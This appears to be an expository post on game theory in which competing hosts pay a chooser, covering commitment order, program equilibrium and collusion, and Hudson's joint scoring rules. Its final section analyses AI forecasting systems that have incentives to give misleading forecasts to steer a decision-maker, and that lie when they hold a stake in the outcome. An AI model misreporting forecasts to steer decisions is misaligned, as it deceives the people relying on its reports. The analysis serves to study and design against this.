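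The chooser does worse when the hosts reach the efficient outcome. She gets 3 in the truthful equilibrium, compared with 7 when they fail to coordinate. Bernheim and Whinston suggest that sharing an agent may help competitors collude. Conflict between the hosts protects the chooser. With two hosts and a chooser who cares only about money, each host keeps the total value of the efficient box minus the most that its rival could gain from any box. That is 12 − 7 = 5 for A and 12 − 8 = 4 for B. If A valued box 1 at 9 instead of 8, A would still keep 5, but B would keep only 3 and the chooser would get 4.

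There is less reason to expect truthful menus when the hosts can't talk. Hosts never have to pay what they promise for boxes the chooser leaves alone, so they can set those promises in many ways, and each way may support a different result. *Contractual Externalities and Common Agency Equilibria* (Martimort and Stole, 2003) finds a large set of equilibria for the same reason in a related model, where one principal's contract directly affects another's payoff.

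### Ten against six

A simpler case shows what a host gains by committing. Having its box chosen is worth 10 to host A and 6 to host B. Each host promises to pay the chooser only for picking that host's own box. The chooser picks the box with the larger promised payment, or A's box if the promises are equal.

If the hosts promise at the same time, B's truthful promise is 6. A matches it, wins, and keeps 4. In other equilibria, B promises more than 6 because it expects A to match. If B promises 8, A pays 8 and keeps 2, but B would have lost 2 if the chooser had taken its box.

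If A goes first and makes a public promise that it can't change, B will beat any promise below 6. A therefore promises 6 and again keeps 4.

If B goes first, A can match anything up to 10 without losing money, so B can't win. B's promise therefore costs it nothing, and B does equally well whatever it promises. If B never promises more than winning is worth to it, its promise is between 0 and 6. A matches that and keeps between 4 and 10.

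B's promise may depend on the mistakes it thinks A could make. If A might forget to promise anything, B should promise a cent, which would be enough to win. If A might instead promise a random amount between 0 and 10, B's expected gain in that event from promising b is (b/10)(6 − b), which is largest when b is 3, so A would usually pay 3 and keep 7. Prat and Rustichini consider such mistakes in general and find no natural way to say which ones players should expect.

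Finally, suppose A commits in advance to match whatever B promises. Again, no promise B makes can win, so A may end up paying almost nothing. Prat and Rustichini exclude payments that depend on rivals' payments, partly for simplicity and partly because such arrangements seem too complex and fragile for lobbying. But retailers make a similar commitment when they guarantee to match a competitor's price.

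| | A pays | A keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Both promise at the same time (truthful) | 6 | 4 |
| A promises first | 6 | 4 |
| B promises first | 0 to 6 | 4 to 10 |
| A commits to matching B | 0 to 6 | 4 to 10 |

A gains nothing from an unconditional first move, but can gain up to 6 from a conditional commitment, which lets it respond to B as if it moved last. If A could be sure of seeing B's promise before making its own, it wouldn't need to commit, since matching anything below 10 is in its interest anyway. To that extent, the example supports eva_'s view that a host should keep its options open.

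The result also depends on how much the chooser values each dollar a host spends. Bernheim and Whinston consider bidders who can reward the decision-maker at different costs. Suppose each dollar B spends is worth two dollars to the chooser, perhaps because B can cheaply produce something she wants. B's 6 is then worth 12 to her, more than A's 10, so B wins by spending 5. A host like Omega, whose prizes cost it nothing, could outbid any rival that had to pay.

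### Promises made in turn

The four-box example shows the same pattern when the hosts can agree on a compromise. Suppose A goes first and promises the chooser 1 for box 3 and nothing for the others. B can pay nothing and let her take box 3, which is worth 6 to B, or pay 1 to move her to box 2, which also leaves B with 6. In equilibrium, B lets her take box 3. If B goes first, it has to promise 2 for box 3, because box 1 is worth 2 more to A than box 3 is. A then pays nothing.

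| | A keeps | B keeps | Chooser gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same time, each promising only for its favorite box | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Same time, truthful | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| A first, with no needless promises | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| B first, with no needless promises | 6 | 4 | 2 |

Compared with the truthful result, the host that goes first gains nothing, and the host that goes second gains 1 or 2, which the chooser loses.

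Prat and Rustichini prove that when hosts make public promises in turn, in any order, the chooser takes the efficient action in every subgame-perfect equilibrium. The more the later hosts like an action, the less the first host has to pay to bring it about, so the first host considers their interests when deciding which action to aim for.

However, the order doesn't fully determine who pays. In the example, A could also promise 6 for box 1, expecting never to pay it. B would then have to add 5 to box 3 to keep the chooser there. A would still keep 5, but B would keep only 1 and the chooser would get 6. Prat and Rustichini call the equilibria without such promises "thrifty", and show that if any equilibrium of the sequential game is proof against agreements among the hosts, its payoffs are the thrifty ones. With two hosts and a chooser who cares only about money, the truthful equilibrium also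 survives, and it is the same whichever host goes first.

### A chooser who sets a price

So far, the chooser has taken the best promise, as a CDT chooser would. She can do better if the hosts can read her policy before they make their promises. In the ten-against-six game, suppose her policy is to take A's box if it holds at least 9.99 and B's box otherwise. A then pays 9.99 and keeps 0.01. Like refusing a lone committer, this policy would be expensive if A didn't respond to it, because she would have to turn down 6 from A and might get nothing from B.

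A can protect itself by committing to 6 before she chooses her policy, provided she knows about the commitment. She then can't get more than 6 from A, and B won't pay more than 6 either, so she accepts.

A's promise to match B works less well against this chooser than against one who just takes the best promise, because she can give B a reason to bid. Her policy could be to take B's box one time in a thousand if B promises at least 5.99, and always A's if B promises less. B promises 5.99 to get that small chance, A has to match it, and she gets 5.99 whichever box she takes. Dacyn's chooser used the same method to make a host fill its rival's box.

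| What A keeps | Chooser takes the best promise | Chooser picks her policy after any commitment |
|---|---|---|
| A makes no commitment | 4 | about 0 |
| A commits to promising 6 | 4 | 4 |
| A commits to matching B | 4 to 10 | about 4 |

An unconditional commitment is therefore worth 4 to A in the column where it stops the chooser from setting the price. It is worth nothing to A in the other column, because competition from B already sets the price there.

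### Several choosers

Paying for decisions becomes less reliable when a host needs more than one person to agree. In *Games Played through Agents* (2001; published in *Econometrica* in 2003), Prat and Rustichini study several principals who each make promises to several agents.

In one of their examples, a lobby wants to change a law and needs two government bodies to approve. A rival lobby wants to keep the law and needs only one of them to refuse. If the change is worth 3 to the first lobby and the existing law is worth 2 to the second, changing the law is efficient. But the second lobby would pay either body up to 2 to refuse, so the first would have to promise 2 to each, or 4 in all, which is more than the change is worth to it.

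The game has no equilibrium in which both lobbies promise fixed amounts. Prat and Rustichini give a mixed equilibrium in which the first lobby promises each body the same random amount, while the second picks one body at random and promises it a random amount. In this equilibrium, the law changes only about 46% of the time, and the first lobby gains nothing on average.

Their general condition for an equilibrium in fixed promises, which they call balancedness, compares what the principals would gain by moving the agents away from the proposed outcome with what they would lose. In this example, the change must be worth at least twice as much to the first lobby as the existing law is to the second. Letting each payment depend on what both bodies do doesn't help here, and making offers in turn doesn't restore efficiency in general.

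### Commitments that depend on commitments

A's promise to match depends on what B offers. Hosts could also make their commitments depend on each other's commitments. These commitments can become circular, with neither settled until the other is. Hosts can avoid this by acting through computer programs that can read each other's code. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" in 2004 for a situation in which each player submits such a program and nobody could gain by submitting a different one.

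Suppose winning is worth 8 to each of two hosts, and each may promise the chooser either 0 or 2. She takes the larger promise and tosses a coin if they are equal. The table lists A's expected net gain, then B's.

| | B promises 0 | B promises 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A promises 0 | 4, 4 | 0, 6 |
| A promises 2 | 6, 0 | 3, 3 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each host does better by promising 2 whatever the other does, so both promise 2. Each host then keeps 3 on average, and the chooser gets 2.

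Suppose each host submits this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, promise 0. Otherwise, promise 2." Each then keeps 4 and the chooser gets nothing. A host that submitted any other program would face a promise of 2 and keep at most 3, so neither has a reason to change. DiGiovanni, who attributes a program of this type to McAfee, points out that it doesn't require EDT or FDT. Each program reads the other and responds to it, so CDT players can use them too. Exact matching fails when two programs do the same thing but are written differently. DiGiovanni mentions more flexible versions, including programs that look for a logical proof that the other will cooperate.

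Many other agreements work just as well. Suppose both hosts can see the same random number. Their programs could use it to have A promise 2 and B promise 0 with probability q, and to have both promise 0 otherwise. If the programs don't match, both hosts promise 2. A then keeps 4 + 2q on average and B keeps 4 − 4q. B accepts any q up to one quarter, since refusing would leave it with 3. When q is one quarter, A keeps 4.5 on average and the chooser gets 0.5.

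The same method supports every average result that the hosts can reach by mixing the four cells, as long as each keeps at least 3, the most it can guarantee itself when the other tries to minimize what it keeps. In 2010, Adam Kalai and co-authors proved the commitment folk theorem, a general result of this kind for two-player games. It resembles the folk theorem for repeated games, but the players write the punishment into their commitments and need to play the game only once.

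Conditional commitments make the outcome much harder to predict. Without them, anyone who knew the hosts' values could work out that the chooser would get 2, but with them she may get anything from 0 to 2, and each host may keep anything from 3 to 4.5. To predict the result, an observer would also need to know which programs the hosts had written, or what customs they followed when writing them.

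The hosts have the same difficulty. If A's program accepts only the agreement that gives A 4.5 and B's accepts only the one that gives B 4.5, the programs don't match and each host keeps 3. DiGiovanni says conditional commitments can solve problems in which everyone wants the same improvement. He distinguishes these from bargaining problems, in which players want different improvements, and notes that even a prisoner's dilemma can become a bargaining problem once players can randomise together. The players can then start racing again to commit first, this time over whose agreement the programs will enforce.

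Later work extends these ideas to settings closer to the hosts'. Takuro Yamashita showed in 2010 that principals who compete for the same agents can also support a wide range of outcomes, by making their contracts depend on what the agents report about the other principals' offers. His construction needs at least three agents, so that a single false report stands out, but the hosts have only one chooser. DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton consider players who can commit to reveal private information only if the others' commitments meet certain conditions. B could use such a commitment to tell A how much it values winning without letting A exploit the information.

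### Predictors paid for accuracy

In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2025) asks how to reward predictors so that they have no incentive to influence the decision. His predictors are AI systems that only make forecasts. A decision-maker asks them what would happen under each available action, chooses an action, and later scores the forecasts for it.

A single predictor has a reason to mislead her even if it cares only about its score. In one of Hudson's examples, a hospital patient has a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. Suppose the predictor's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. An honest predictor expects a score of −0.50 if the patient gets the care and −0.33 if not, because the outcome is easier to predict without care. It therefore does better by claiming that the care would make things worse.

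Hudson cites an earlier result by Othman and Sandholm, which shows that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can reliably prevent a lone predictor from steering a decision-maker who always takes the action with the best forecast.

His solution uses at least two predictors. Each receives its own score minus the average score of the others, so the payments always add up to zero. The decision-maker looks at the most favorable forecast that anyone has given for each action and takes the action that looks best. Hudson proves that, if all the predictors know the true probabilities:

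- honest forecasting by everyone is an equilibrium;
- in every equilibrium, she takes the action that she would prefer if she knew the truth;
- whichever action she takes, a predictor strictly loses by having misreported its probabilities, and it never gains by misreporting those of the other actions.

Steering her toward a more predictable action no longer benefits a predictor, because it raises every predictor's score equally. The proof also shows why the predictors can't settle on a shared lie. Suppose both claim that extra care would leave the patient with a 95% chance of dying. If one switches to the true figure of 20%, the hospital provides the care. The honest predictor's raw score then averages −0.50 and the other's averages −2.41, so the honest one gains 1.91 and the other loses the same amount.

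These predictors gain nothing from precommitment. An honest forecast has the highest expected score for any action, so an honest predictor never expects less than zero after the subtraction. If one predictor commits to a false forecast, the others can still each expect at least zero by being honest. Since the payments sum to zero, the committed predictor can't expect more than zero.

Hudson also proves that only zero-sum competition achieves this, and reports that it improved both accuracy and decisions in a simple simulated environment. But the assumption that every predictor knows the true probabilities is strong. The theorem also establishes only a weak incentive to be honest about the actions not taken, so the decision-maker may still learn little about those actions.

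The LessWrong hosts also play a zero-sum game among themselves, but they win by influencing the choice. This is true even in the five-box game, which rewards accurate bets, because a host bets on which box the chooser will pick and can make the bet correct by getting the chooser to pick that box. Hudson's predictors forecast what will happen after each choice, and the choice alone can't give one of them an advantage over another.

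Hudson's result fails if a predictor also has a stake in the decision. Suppose one of the hospital's two predictors gains V whenever the patient goes without extra care. It can secure that outcome by claiming that the risk without care is just under 20%, because the hospital acts on the most favorable forecast for each option. The false forecast lowers its expected score by about 1.15, so it lies whenever V is larger than that. A host that values winning at 10 would keep trying to influence the chooser unless the penalty for inaccuracy were much larger.
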